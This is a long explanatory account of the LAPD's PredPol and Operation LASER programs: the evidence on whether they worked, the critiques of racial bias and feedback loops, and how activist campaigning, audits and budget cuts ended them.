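The sources disagree about some details. The Inspector General's 2019 audit describes each box as a "500 square foot area", which appears to be an error for 500 by 500 feet, or almost six acres. The research trial used squares 150 meters (492 feet) on a side, chosen to match a city block in Foothill. The audit also reports that the software analyzed ten years of crime data, while the trial used one year. By 2019 the LAPD was using PredPol only for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles. Each Area received a map with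 red boxes for each of the day's two shifts.

### The trial against crime analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the algorithm against human crime analysts in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The main trial ran in the LAPD's Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest Areas between November 2011 and January 2013. The algorithm and an LAPD analyst separately produced maps predicting where burglary, car theft or theft from cars would happen, usually marking 20 boxes for each shift. A random draw then decided which map officers would get that day. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers used the algorithm's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261.

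The algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than the analysts'. On the days officers used them, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.2 percent of the targeted crimes and the analysts' boxes contained 2.2 percent. In Kent, England, where the researchers compared forecasts without giving them to officers, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8 percent of crimes in one district against 6.8 percent for the analyst's, and 6.8 percent against 4.0 percent in another. These shares are large for the area the boxes covered, which was about 1 percent of Southwest and even less of the other districts. But more than nine in ten crimes happened outside the boxes.

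The algorithm also saved labor because it ran automatically at four in the morning. The Los Angeles analysts each spent an hour and a half to two hours a day studying maps and crime reports, and mostly put their boxes where crimes had just occurred.

The company's selling point was that the boxes moved as crime did. In Southwest, however, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, compared with 27 percent of the analysts' boxes. After 30 days, 62 percent of the algorithm's boxes were still there. The algorithm may have done better than the analysts largely because it kept returning to places with a long record of crime, which police had been finding with pins on a map for decades.

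The best-known result is that patrols following the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 percent. The researchers calculated this by comparing each day's crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. Officers averaged about 617 minutes a day per Area, which corresponds to 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the estimated 58 with no patrols in the boxes. On analyst days, the decline per minute of patrol was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

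The random draw decided which map officers got but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went when they were free, which is more likely when less is happening, so days with more patrol time might have had less crime anyway. This problem would also affect the analyst days, where the decline was weaker, so it may not account for the whole result. Still, the 7.4 percent figure is weaker evidence than a fully randomized comparison would give.

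A more direct test is to compare crime on the two kinds of day, which the trial's published counts make possible.

| Area | Crimes caught by algorithm's boxes | Crimes caught by analyst's boxes | Crimes per day with algorithm's map | Crimes per day with analyst's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 6.4% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 3.4% | 1.6% | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 3.9% | 2.2% | 8.4 | 8.4 |

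The algorithm predicted about twice as many crimes as the analysts did in each Area, but the number of crimes that took place barely differed. Daily counts ranged from 1 to 18, and that variation could hide a small benefit. The counts also don't show whether patrolling the boxes was better than not patrolling them, because officers had boxes every day. In a 2018 follow-up, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledged that the data were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had, but the article opens by stating that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented.

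The 2015 trial's seven authors all had some stake in its outcome. The published version discloses that five of them, including PredPol's two founders, held stock in the company. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. One was Sean Malinowski, who had spoken for the LAPD at the 2009 symposium and was by then the department's chief of staff. The authors projected that, compared with no patrols in the boxes, the algorithm would save $17 million a year across Los Angeles and the analysts' maps would save $8 million.

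Outside reviewers have rated the trial more favorably. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in the university database that also summarizes the LASER study, rates it "very rigorous" and "effective". Trials of similar methods have had mixed results. According to *Chicago's predictive policing pilot* (2016), a 2014 trial by Hunt and colleagues found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing, possibly because the trial was too small to detect one. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) reported that property crime fell where marked cars patrolled the predicted squares, but the squares were so small that a statistically reliable result was hard to get.

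### How much time officers spent in the boxes

Officers in the trial spent an average of 20 minutes in a box at each stop. Using vehicle-tracking data for January 2019, the Inspector General found that officers had visited 1,359 boxes 24,247 times, but about three quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. On most of these short visits, officers were probably driving through on their way somewhere else.

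Visits were also spread unevenly across the boxes. Police went to a third of the boxes three times or fewer that month. One box had 458 visits because it contained a police building, and other boxes with many visits were at busy intersections and shopping centers. Five visits supposedly lasted more than ten hours, but the officers' logs showed them working elsewhere for much of that time.

The visits totaled 1,293 hours, or about two hours a day for each of the city's 21 Areas. This is about a fifth of the time officers spent in the algorithm's boxes during the trial. Even if the trial's estimate of one crime prevented for every 1,000 minutes is right, two hours a day would prevent less than one crime a week in each Area. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the department's figures.

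The department also had no reliable count of the hours. One system used the cars' tracking devices, and another relied on officers to log in and out of a box on their computers. In the Devonshire Area, officers' entries added up to 3,877 hours for the year, while the tracking devices recorded 901. In Harbor, the totals were 9 and 373. Citywide, officer-entered hours rose 41 percent between 2017 and 2018 and vehicle crime fell 3 percent, but the Inspector General did not take the comparison further because the data were so poor. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reported that the department could not show whether the program worked.

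The Inspector General concluded that the effect on residents also seemed limited, since most visits were short and most boxes received only a few a month. That is reasonable for most boxes, but it doesn't account for those that police visited dozens of times, and tracking data cannot show what happened when officers got out of their cars. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told MuckRock that the audit had ignored the program's human and civil rights impact.

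### Arrests inside the boxes

Arrest records from the trial give some evidence about what officers did. In the 2018 follow-up, Brantingham and colleagues found that the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The total number of arrests in each Area was about the same, or slightly lower, on algorithm days.

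Inside the boxes, however, there were about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, which the researchers attributed to the larger amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Southwest had 10.7 arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes and 10.3 in the analyst's. The figures were 5.6 and 7.0 in North Hollywood, and 8.5 and 14.9 in Foothill. On this measure, the algorithm did not make officers more likely to arrest people, but residents of its boxes would still have seen more arrests.

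The study compared two methods of choosing boxes, and police picked both the analysts and the information they used. If the analysts' maps already sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, the comparison would not reveal the same bias in an algorithm. The paper acknowledges that it could not determine whether the arrests themselves were biased. It also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. This is a large gap, because by the paper's own figures only 24,000 of the LAPD's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public were arrests.

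Two of the three authors were founders and directors of PredPol, but they limited their conclusion to reported burglaries and vehicle crimes. They wrote that there might be reason for pessimism if police used the same method on arrests or on crimes that officers have wide discretion to pursue.

### The feedback loop

The most influential criticism of PredPol concerns that kind of data. For *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran the published version of the algorithm on 2010 records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When they simulated officers finding more drug crime wherever the software sent them, the forecasts pointed to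 the same places more and more strongly.

Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police records show 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other, only because officers used to patrol the first one more. The department sends out one patrol a day and divides its visits according to the records, so the first neighborhood gets 60 of every 100. On each visit, officers have a one in ten chance of finding a crime. After 1,000 visits, they have added 60 incidents to the first neighborhood's record and 40 to the second's, bringing the totals to 120 and 80. The new data seem to confirm that the first neighborhood has 50 percent more crime, even though both have the same amount.

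A small real difference in crime rates makes matters worse. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this with a model in which colored balls in an urn stand for recorded crimes. Each day someone draws a ball at random to decide which neighborhood an officer visits, and adds a ball of that color if the officer finds a crime. Suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in one neighborhood and 11 percent in the other. If visits matched crime rates, the second neighborhood would get about 52 percent of them. But it gains records slightly faster, so it gets more visits, which bring in still more records. Officers record nothing in places they do not go, so the records never correct the imbalance. In the long run, the second neighborhood's share of visits approaches 100 percent.

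PredPol is more complicated than the urn model, since it drops old crimes from its data and ranks thousands of boxes. When the researchers ran its algorithm on the Oakland data, the forecasts swung widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the correct rates. In simulations, they brought the forecasts back to roughly the correct rates by discarding some of the incidents officers discovered before giving the data to the software. If police spend 90 percent of their time in one neighborhood, the department should discard 90 percent of the incidents its officers discover there.

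### Drug arrests and stolen cars

The proof of a feedback loop depends on who finds the crime. Police discover most drug offenses, so the records reflect where officers patrol. Car owners usually discover and report thefts themselves, whether or not an officer has been on the street that week. Brantingham and colleagues defended the company by pointing out that the LAPD did not use PredPol for drug crime. They argued that any loop in reported crime would lead police toward places where residents were calling for help.

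Ensign and colleagues also worked out a formula for what happens when residents report some of the crime. With the same rates of 10 and 11 percent, and equal weight on reports and police discoveries, the second neighborhood gets about 53.6 percent of the visits instead of the correct 52.4 percent. Without the reports, it would get all of them. The error grows with the gap between neighborhoods. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, the formula gives the one with more incidents about 60 percent of the visits instead of 57. If the data contain only residents' reports, the feedback loop in this model disappears.

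HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, in which Lum's organization answers critics of the Oakland study, contends that the algorithm would skew even initially representative data. This follows if police find additional crime in the places they target, as the simulation assumes. That assumption is safe for drug possession but doubtful for car theft. The Oakland study is therefore good evidence of what PredPol could do with drug data, but weak evidence of what it did in Los Angeles.

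Data on vehicle crime are also incomplete, because victims do not report every theft. If people in one neighborhood trust the police less or have no insurance claim to make, more of their losses will be missing. A simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia, found that an algorithm of this type placed fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true level of crime, which would leave those districts with fewer patrols. Officers sent to a box to prevent car theft can also stop people there for other reasons. These stops would not feed back into PredPol, but field interview cards from them could end up in the records that LASER teams read each day.

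For reported crime, the loop may run backward. If a patrol car deters thieves, the box has fewer reports, its rate drops, and the software sends the car elsewhere. The best test of this is *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023), an outside economist's study of a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol and shared its data on condition of anonymity. Its population is between 15 and 20 percent Black, which rules out Los Angeles. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added burglary to the crimes it used for its daytime forecasts, so some boxes that would have appeared on officers' maps no longer did. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones they would have seen without the change.

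Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents for every 1,000 boxes on the officers' maps, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring boxes. As each district had 24 boxes a shift, this comes to about one fewer crime in each district every two weeks. Traffic incidents seemed to rise. Jabri also found that racial disparities in arrests widened. Police arrested fewer white people for serious violent crime in the boxes, without a matching fall for Black people, and traffic arrests of Black people seemed to rise.

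These results are the strongest independent evidence that PredPol patrols prevented some crime, but they also show a kind of harm that Brantingham and colleagues did not find in Los Angeles. The direction of the feedback loop depended on the type of crime. Patrols reduced serious crime, which would lower a box's predicted risk, but they seem to have increased recorded traffic violations, which would raise it if a department fed them into the software. Since this jurisdiction forecast robbery, assault and shots fired as well as car theft, its results may not apply to a city that forecast only vehicle crime.

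### Compared with ordinary hot-spot policing

A department that gives up PredPol will probably go back to some other map of past crimes, so whether PredPol is more biased than that map matters more than how biased it is. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with crime records from Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They simulated 300 days of patrols with PredPol's algorithm and with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, one using a month of crime data and the other at least a year. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

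PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighborhoods in five scenarios when the researchers measured the share of police each group received, and in six when they adjusted for the amount of crime. But its bias usually grew faster than the other methods' did. The distribution of police among neighborhoods became steadily more unequal in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month map, and in three with the long-term map. The researchers warned that PredPol might lose its advantage in a longer simulation.

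The direction of the bias also changed with the data. PredPol shifted police toward Black neighborhoods when the researchers used only aggravated assaults, but mostly toward white ones when they used all crimes. This undermines the idea that the algorithm is biased against Black neighborhoods wherever a city installs it. But it doesn't show that PredPol is unbiased, because the simulation treated Baltimore's police records as a complete account of crime and gave every neighborhood the same reporting rate. Much of the argument about racial bias is about those two assumptions. The simulation also left out any effect of patrols on crime.

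An abolitionist would object to the comparison. If hot-spot policing is also biased, the coalition would oppose both. But for a police chief or city council choosing between the two maps, the Baltimore results give reason to doubt that dropping PredPol alone would make patrols fairer.

### Which neighborhoods the boxes covered

Nobody outside PredPol and its customers could check real forecasts from many cities until reporters found them on the open internet. A page on the LAPD's website linked to an unprotected cloud storage site where the company kept files for dozens of departments. Reporters from Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded the files in June 2020 and again in January 2021. The files contained 7.8 million forecasts for 70 places, including forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain, which shows that the method could be applied to any events a customer chose to count.

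The reporters analyzed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties, including Los Angeles from February 2018 to April 2020, and matched them with census data for block groups, which are areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. Overall, the neighborhoods with the most forecasts had a larger share of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and those with the fewest had a larger share of white residents. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups that received fewer forecasts than the median or none at all, while most Black residents did in only four. In 27 jurisdictions, poor households were overrepresented in the most targeted areas.

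Because a block group is much larger than a PredPol box, the reporters also looked at individual blocks in 131 block groups with stable populations. In about two thirds of these block groups, the forecasts clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents. The same was true in 78 percent of the 46 with a white majority.

The pattern is clear, but it has more than one explanation. The reporters compared forecasts with population and did not test whether the boxes went beyond the places where residents reported the most crime. The company based its defense on that point. In 2018, Brantingham, Mohler and others had published a study estimating that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have brought Latino areas two to four times as much patrol as white areas, and Black areas one and a half to two and a half times as much. They found an adjustment that would narrow the gap but make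 the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would have taken protection away from the neighborhoods with the most victims. The chief executive also said the company had not given the study to its police customers because it was independent academic work, but one of the company's founders had led it.

The reporters also filed more than 100 records requests to find out what police did with the forecasts, but only 11 departments supplied usable arrest data. In those places, the arrest rate in a box was about the same whether or not PredPol had marked it that day. Officers may have ignored the boxes or only driven through them, as many did in Los Angeles. Either would weaken both the company's claim to have prevented crime and the critics' claim that the software drove arrests. The reporters concluded that PredPol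 at best reproduced the way officers already policed and would at worst reinforce it, if departments followed its advice.

### Accuracy in Plainfield, and the end of the company

By then the company had changed its name to Geolitica. In October 2023 The Markup published a second analysis, this time of the accuracy of the forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than half of 1 percent of the forecasts matched a crime later reported to the police.

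The figure can't be compared directly with the 4.2 percent from the Los Angeles trial, because the trial measured the share of crimes that happened inside a box, while The Markup measured the share of boxes in which a crime happened. On The Markup's measure, the algorithm did little better in Los Angeles. In Southwest, it marked about 4,680 boxes on the days when officers used its map, and 38 crimes happened in them, a success rate of about 0.8 percent, or one crime for every 120 or so boxes.

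The forecasts may have been useful despite the low rate. Patrols that prevent crime make correct forecasts look wrong, and even the riskiest small box in a city will rarely have a crime in a given 12 hours. But the low rate means that a forecast is weak evidence that a crime will happen in that box at that time, so it gives officers no good reason to treat the people there as suspects.

The LAPD changed how it used PredPol in October 2019 and dropped it altogether in April 2020. In August 2023, SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, told investors that it was absorbing Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers. Geolitica was to shut down at the end of that year.

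## How the coalition campaigned, and why the programs ended

Operation LASER was still growing when the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition requested the program's records in 2017. The LAPD had added three or four Areas to the program each year since 2015 and planned to add the last five in 2019. The coalition had no vote on the program, but it could use the state's public records law, organize residents, and speak at the Police Commission's weekly meetings.

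### Suing for the records

The California Public Records Act gives a public agency 10 days to decide whether it holds records it must release, and up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. If the agency stalls, the person who asked can go to court, and a judge can order the release and make the agency pay that person's legal fees, which makes such suits affordable for a group run mostly by volunteers.

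On May 10, 2017, Hamid Khan asked the LAPD for LASER's grant applications and evaluations, the criteria for choosing Chronic Offenders, the names of the databases that Palantir searched, and every Chronic Offender Bulletin. The department took almost a month to answer and then asked for another 14 days. When the coalition wrote again in July, the department promised the records by July 29. The records had not arrived by February 13, 2018, when the coalition sued, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*.

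The coalition and the National Lawyers Guild had brought an earlier suit over Suspicious Activity Reporting, which ended in a settlement in 2017. The city handed over hundreds of records and paid about $30,000 in legal fees, the coalition's lawyer Colleen Flynn said in Government Technology's *Activists File Lawsuit Over LAPD's Predictive Policing Program*. The LASER suit moved more slowly. Its trial date was in August 2019, four months after the program ended, so no judge's ruling forced the LAPD to act.

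The LAPD may have delayed partly because it had little to release about its criteria for Chronic Offenders. When the Inspector General later asked for documents on LASER, the department supplied only two on how to choose them and follow up on them. That does not explain the delay over the grant applications or the bulletins, which certainly existed. The coalition came to suspect that the delays were deliberate, and its *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor* (2021) cites a confidential police memo that, according to the coalition, suggested a policy of obstructing and delaying its requests in particular.

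### Meetings, surveys and the 2018 report

The Intercept reported in 2016 that the coalition held open meetings on the first Monday of every month. Between meetings, its Skid Row office was open to the neighborhood. In *Do Algorithms Have a Place in Policing?*, Moravec (2019) described a constant stream of people asking for toiletries or for advice on dealing with prying officers.

Organizers had already used surveys and petitions in a separate campaign against police drones. The Drone-Free LAPD Campaign's *The Drone Report* (2016) drew on more than 200 surveys, several focus groups and a petition with over 3,000 signatures. Such surveys collect people's experiences and start conversations with people who may come to the next meeting. They can't measure opinion across the city, because they include only people organizers manage to reach.

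On May 8, 2018, the coalition published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, its main report on predictive policing. It combined police data on stops and arrests, an account of how LASER and PredPol worked, and the survey of 300 residents.

One of the coalition's main arguments, reported by Courthouse News, was that officers would treat hot spots and bulletins as grounds for suspicion and so find it easier to justify stops and searches. To detain someone, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting that this person is involved in a crime. A hot spot only identifies a place, and a bulletin mostly describes someone's past. The concern had some basis, since one Area's bulletins had included instructions to stop the person described.

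The report's figures on race were less useful as evidence about the two programs. Of 484,000 pedestrians officers stopped between July 2012 and June 2014, 33 percent were Black, 46 percent were Latino and 17 percent were white. Among 387,000 arrests in the same period, the shares were 28, 44 and 18 percent. Black people were heavily overrepresented in both. But LASER ran only in Newton until 2015, so citywide figures from before then are almost useless for judging its effects. They better support another of the coalition's points, that any bias in whom officers stopped would carry over into the scores.

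The coalition also reported that the LAPD had produced more than 800 Chronic Offender Bulletins, more than the number of people in the database. Both counts could be right, since the database lacked some early records and one person could have had several bulletins.

### Asking for an audit while demanding abolition

The coalition wrote the report as a case for abolition. According to the summary on the Community Resource Hub, it makes no policy recommendations and does not seek more transparency or oversight, because the coalition considers policing "flawed by design". The coalition had taken a similar position in December 2016, when its letter "Profit Driven Racist Policing" criticized Upturn, a Washington advocacy group, for writing about predictive policing without a thorough investigation.

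Yet in Los Angeles the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked for both transparency and oversight. It wanted the LAPD to disclose where the hot spots were, how many people police had shot in them, who was on the lists, and how a person could contest being listed. Its petition, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol & Operation LASER Immediately!*, called on the LAPD to end both programs immediately and on the Commission to order "a thorough audit" that would expose human rights violations. The coalition made the same request in a letter to the Inspector General. The order of the documents on its *Abolish Carceral Technologies* suggests that it sent the letter before the Inspector General's report came out.

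The two demands are consistent if the purpose of an audit is to expose a program rather than repair it. But the coalition could not control what the city did with the findings. The auditor worked for the Police Commission and, as was always likely for someone in that position, recommended better management.

### The hearing of July 2018

The Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing at City Hall on July 24, 2018. The LAPD's notice (2018) listed presentations from the Inspector General's office, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the coalition and the department, with time for public comment.

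In a heated debate, coalition members held signs such as "Crime Data is Racist", and Jamie Garcia said that data "is a weapon", according to Resist's *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* (2018). LAPD commanders defended their methods.

Michel Moore had succeeded Charlie Beck as chief only weeks before the hearing. In the LAPD's *100 Day Report*, an account of his first months in the job, Moore presented the hearing as part of the department's own continuing review of its data strategies. The department's next steps suggest that the hearing had an effect. It told its Areas to stop entering data into the Chronic Offender database, and in August it suspended the Chronic Offender Program. It didn't announce the suspension, and the public found out only in March 2019.

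On August 14 the commissioners voted unanimously for an audit. Shane Murphy Goldsmith introduced the motion and wanted to know whether the programs worked and what they had done to communities of color. The commissioners also passed a motion by Cynthia McClain-Hill, who was about to leave the Commission, to review and modify the bulletins. She thought the LAPD should discontinue them. Khan told the meeting that anything short of dismantling the programs would be "smoke and mirrors".

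Courthouse News reported that the audit would cover LASER, PredPol and Suspicious Activity Reporting, the coalition's oldest target. But in the Inspector General's account of the motion, the third program was ELUCD, a platform for surveying public opinion, so the review did not cover Suspicious Activity Reporting.

### What the audit asked

Inspector General Mark Smith presented the audit on March 12, 2019. Smith's staff had compared LASER with its stated goals, assessed its effects on people and places as far as the data allowed, and looked for ways to improve it, but had not considered whether police should score people at all.

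The audit was friendly to the department. Smith found its staff "very open and receptive" and was encouraged by its plans. By then the LAPD was already designing a narrower, centrally overseen version of the Chronic Offender Program. Smith recommended written guidelines, formal training and stricter control over who went on a list. He did not recommend ending either program.

The coalition complained that the audit neglected civil rights and that Smith had left out the community's part in asking for it, according to MuckRock. The audit's introduction mentions the coalition's presentation at the July hearing, but not its request. At the hearing on the audit, Khan objected to the language of data, which he said turned people into numbers and statistics, according to MyNewsLA (2019).

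The LAPD pointed out that its formulas did not use race. The coalition answered that gang membership and parole status served as proxies for it, because Black and Latino people make up a large share of gang members and parolees. This is a strong argument against LASER, whose point system counted both factors, but not against PredPol, which did not score people.

Moore told the Commission that day that "data-driven strategies improve policing", according to CBS News. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, doubted that the department had learned much. He told CBS that the real lesson was to involve the people a new technology would affect before choosing it.

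### The end of LASER

Moore answered the audit in a five-page memo on April 5, 2019, saying the LAPD would permanently stop using Chronic Offender Bulletins. Officers would go back to tracking people on parole or recently out of jail and to interviewing witnesses, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. The department would keep its location-based programs while it revised them. One idea was to look for "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, the size of a PredPol box.

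The Commission discussed the memo on April 9. Moore said the bulletins' results had not been good enough to keep them despite criticism and doubts about whether the formula "truly was fair and unbiased". Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department would not also suspend the location-based tools until it had finished revising them. Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage, and Bonner compared revising the tools while using them to repairing a car while driving it down the highway.

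Moore defended the programs more broadly, arguing that they had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years and that police needed some way to find hot spots. "If not this, then what?" he asked. The claim about crime rates is weak for the same reason as the one about Newton's homicides. His question was harder for the coalition to answer, at least in a way that would persuade listeners who did not already want fewer police.

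Many in the audience wanted all the programs ended. According to KABC's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* (2019), Pete White of the Los Angeles Community Action Network objected to Moore calling the program an experiment when residents had to find ways to save their lives from it. Khan said that "precision policing", the department's new phrase, meant that police would keep tracking people. Protesters repeatedly interrupted the meeting.

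The next day Moore and other LAPD leaders ended the rest of LASER, including the zones. Josh Rubenstein, the department's chief spokesman, said the data was inconsistent and the LAPD wanted to reassess it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). He added that police leaders recognized the concerns of the commissioners and the public. Goldsmith said the decision recognized that the programs had "eroded public trust", and thanked the residents who had long raised concerns. Garcia welcomed the end of the zones but called the lack of any investigation into the program's impact "a complete failure".

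### What ended LASER

The campaign's clearest effect was on the Commission. The coalition spent months pressing for an audit and got a hearing, followed three weeks later by a unanimous vote. It also needed an ally on the Commission. The coalition rarely praises officials, but its *Demand Letter to the LA Police Commission* (2019) credited McClain-Hill with the courage to demand the hearing and the audit. The American Civil Liberties Union had also argued against the programs.

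The department suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018, before the Inspector General had published anything, so the audit cannot explain the decision. The most likely cause is public criticism at the July hearing. But the department kept working through the winter on a replacement, which would have used a smaller, better-documented list.

The reaction to the audit probably stopped that plan. On March 12 the LAPD still intended to revise the program, but Moore dropped it less than four weeks later. The audit had given reporters and commissioners figures that the coalition could not have produced itself, especially on how few violent arrests many of the listed people had. The Appeal's *LAPD retreats from 'predictive policing,' for now* attributed the chief's retreat to both community criticism and the audit. The zones lasted five days longer than the bulletins. On Tuesday Moore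 defended location-based policing, and a commissioner asked him to pause it. He ended the zones on Wednesday.

The department also had its own reasons to end LASER. The program's data was messy, Areas ran it differently, and the new chief had not created it. Money may also have mattered, since the LAPD had spent nearly all of its federal grants for LASER by September 2018. But no official gave this as a reason, and the department had planned to start LASER in five more Areas the following year.

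In its October letter, the coalition claimed that without its reports, its lawsuit and community pressure, LASER would still be running and would have reached all 21 Areas by 2020. The expansion claim matches the LAPD's own schedule. The claim that LASER would have survived is plausible but impossible to prove, since a new chief might have reviewed an expensive and untidy program anyway. The campaign contributed to the end of LASER, which would probably have lasted longer without it. The campaign did not persuade the department that LASER was racist, and Moore admitted only to doubts about whether the formula was fair.

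### Pressure on the university

The coalition also targeted the research behind PredPol. The LAPD and the company could answer critics by citing a randomized trial in a respected journal, so the coalition and its academic allies argued that the trial was not independent and that such research was unethical in itself.

Sixty-eight faculty members and graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote to the Police Commission on April 2, 2019, asking it to reject that research. They argued that Jeffrey Brantingham could not objectively judge a product he had helped create, and said the LAPD had paid him. Graduate students read from the letter at the April 9 meeting. A month later, a columnist for UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2019), called PredPol a "racist, culturally ignorant algorithm".

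Andrea Bertozzi, a UCLA mathematician, member of the National Academy of Sciences, and co-author of the 2015 trial, replied in the Daily Bruin that there was "no merit" to the accusations and that the column had maligned a colleague's work. The letter was right that Brantingham had a conflict of interest, but that alone does not make the trial's result false. The stronger objection was that the trial's own crime counts barely differed whichever map officers used.

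The coalition also objected to how Brantingham thought about crime. In its petition, it quoted him comparing a thief who chooses between a Honda and a Lexus to a hunter-gatherer who chooses between a wildebeest and a gazelle. Brantingham was making a point about how people weigh the drawbacks and rewards of their choices, but the coalition saw an anthropologist comparing the residents of heavily policed neighborhoods to hunters in the wild.

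By October, the coalition counted more than 450 academics calling for an end to PredPol. Its campaign against UCLA continued after the LAPD stopped using the software. Through a records request, the coalition learned that the UCLA Foundation had bought a stake in PredPol. The LAPD found more than 1,690 records of communications with Brantingham but refused to release any, saying that reviewing them would be too much work. The coalition sued for the records in 2021.

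### New rules for PredPol

The LAPD kept using PredPol after the audit that helped end LASER. When Moore and Assistant Chief Robert Arcos brought revised rules to the Commission on October 15, 2019, they emphasized that the software predicted only places and did not identify suspects or residents.

In July the *Los Angeles Times* had reported that many other police departments had dropped PredPol because it did not reduce crime and mostly gave officers information they already had. The LAPD chose instead to manage it better. It would set up a unit to oversee all its data-driven strategies, consult community groups before starting new data programs, and report regularly on the people and places it targeted. Officers would stop using their computers to log time in the boxes, a method that had produced unreliable totals, and the department would stop using words such as "dosage". It planned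 to issue a manual within weeks, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019).

Commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa also had a conflict of interest. In 2014 a nonprofit she ran had accepted $7,500 from PredPol, which was then trying to expand within the LAPD. She said that Mayor Eric Garcetti had asked her to take the money. She did not disclose the donation at earlier meetings, and she withdrew from the October discussion after the newspaper reported it. The coalition called the donation a bribe, but the reporting does not establish that it bought a vote.

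Khan gave the commissioners the academics' letter and told the meeting, "There is no kinder, gentler predictive policing system." He said that dropping a few words was "sanitizing" the program. When some people disrupted public comment, officials ordered everyone to leave, but most stayed. The crowd left after an officer declared an unlawful assembly. The coalition says police removed people violently. The commissioners then voted 3–0 to accept the new rules, without the public in the room.

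The coalition had disrupted meetings before, including less prominent ones. The Appeal described a meeting where the Commission was voting on a donation to turn a conference room into a Community Safety Operations Center, one of the LAPD's data-policing hubs. Protesters shouted "shame!" until officials ejected them. Such disruption attracts reporters and makes it hard for commissioners to pass a program as routine business, but it can also give commissioners a reason to continue without their critics, as they did in October.

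One week later the coalition demanded that the Commission annul the vote and hold a new public hearing. The commissioners who supported the rules saw them as an improvement. Bonner was "encouraged by the focus on greater oversight", and Eileen Decker, the Commission's president, asked Smith to keep checking that PredPol did not affect some communities more than others.

### Why PredPol ended

On March 9, 2020, the coalition again asked the Commission to end PredPol. *Letter to LA Police Commission Re Predpol* (Khan, 2020) cited Jamie McBride, an official of the police officers' union, who had told a Dallas television station that predictive policing "doesn't work" because criminals would notice the patrols and go somewhere else.

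Five weeks later, in a memo dated April 15, Moore wrote that the LAPD would stop using PredPol immediately, citing the financial effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. BuzzFeed News reported that the mayor had told all city departments to cut spending and that the city had frozen new contracts. On April 21, Moore told the Commission that continuing would have cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which the department needed for more central work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020), he still believed that the principles behind the software were valid.

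The coalition rejected this explanation. Khan told BuzzFeed that the decision was clearly the result of organizing, because predictive policing had been thoroughly discredited. *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020), a commentary on the technology site Techdirt that was just as hostile to PredPol, disagreed: "Activists didn't kill it. Neither did the LAPD's oversight."

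A year before Moore cited costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, the Inspector General had recorded that the company was giving the LAPD the software for free. Neither the memo nor Moore's remarks explain where the figure came from. The most likely explanation is that the free arrangement was ending and the company wanted a paid contract. This would fit both the memo's reference to a freeze on new contracts and Moore's phrase "cost projections", which describes future spending. Moore may instead have been counting the cost of the October rules, including the new unit, the training and the reports.

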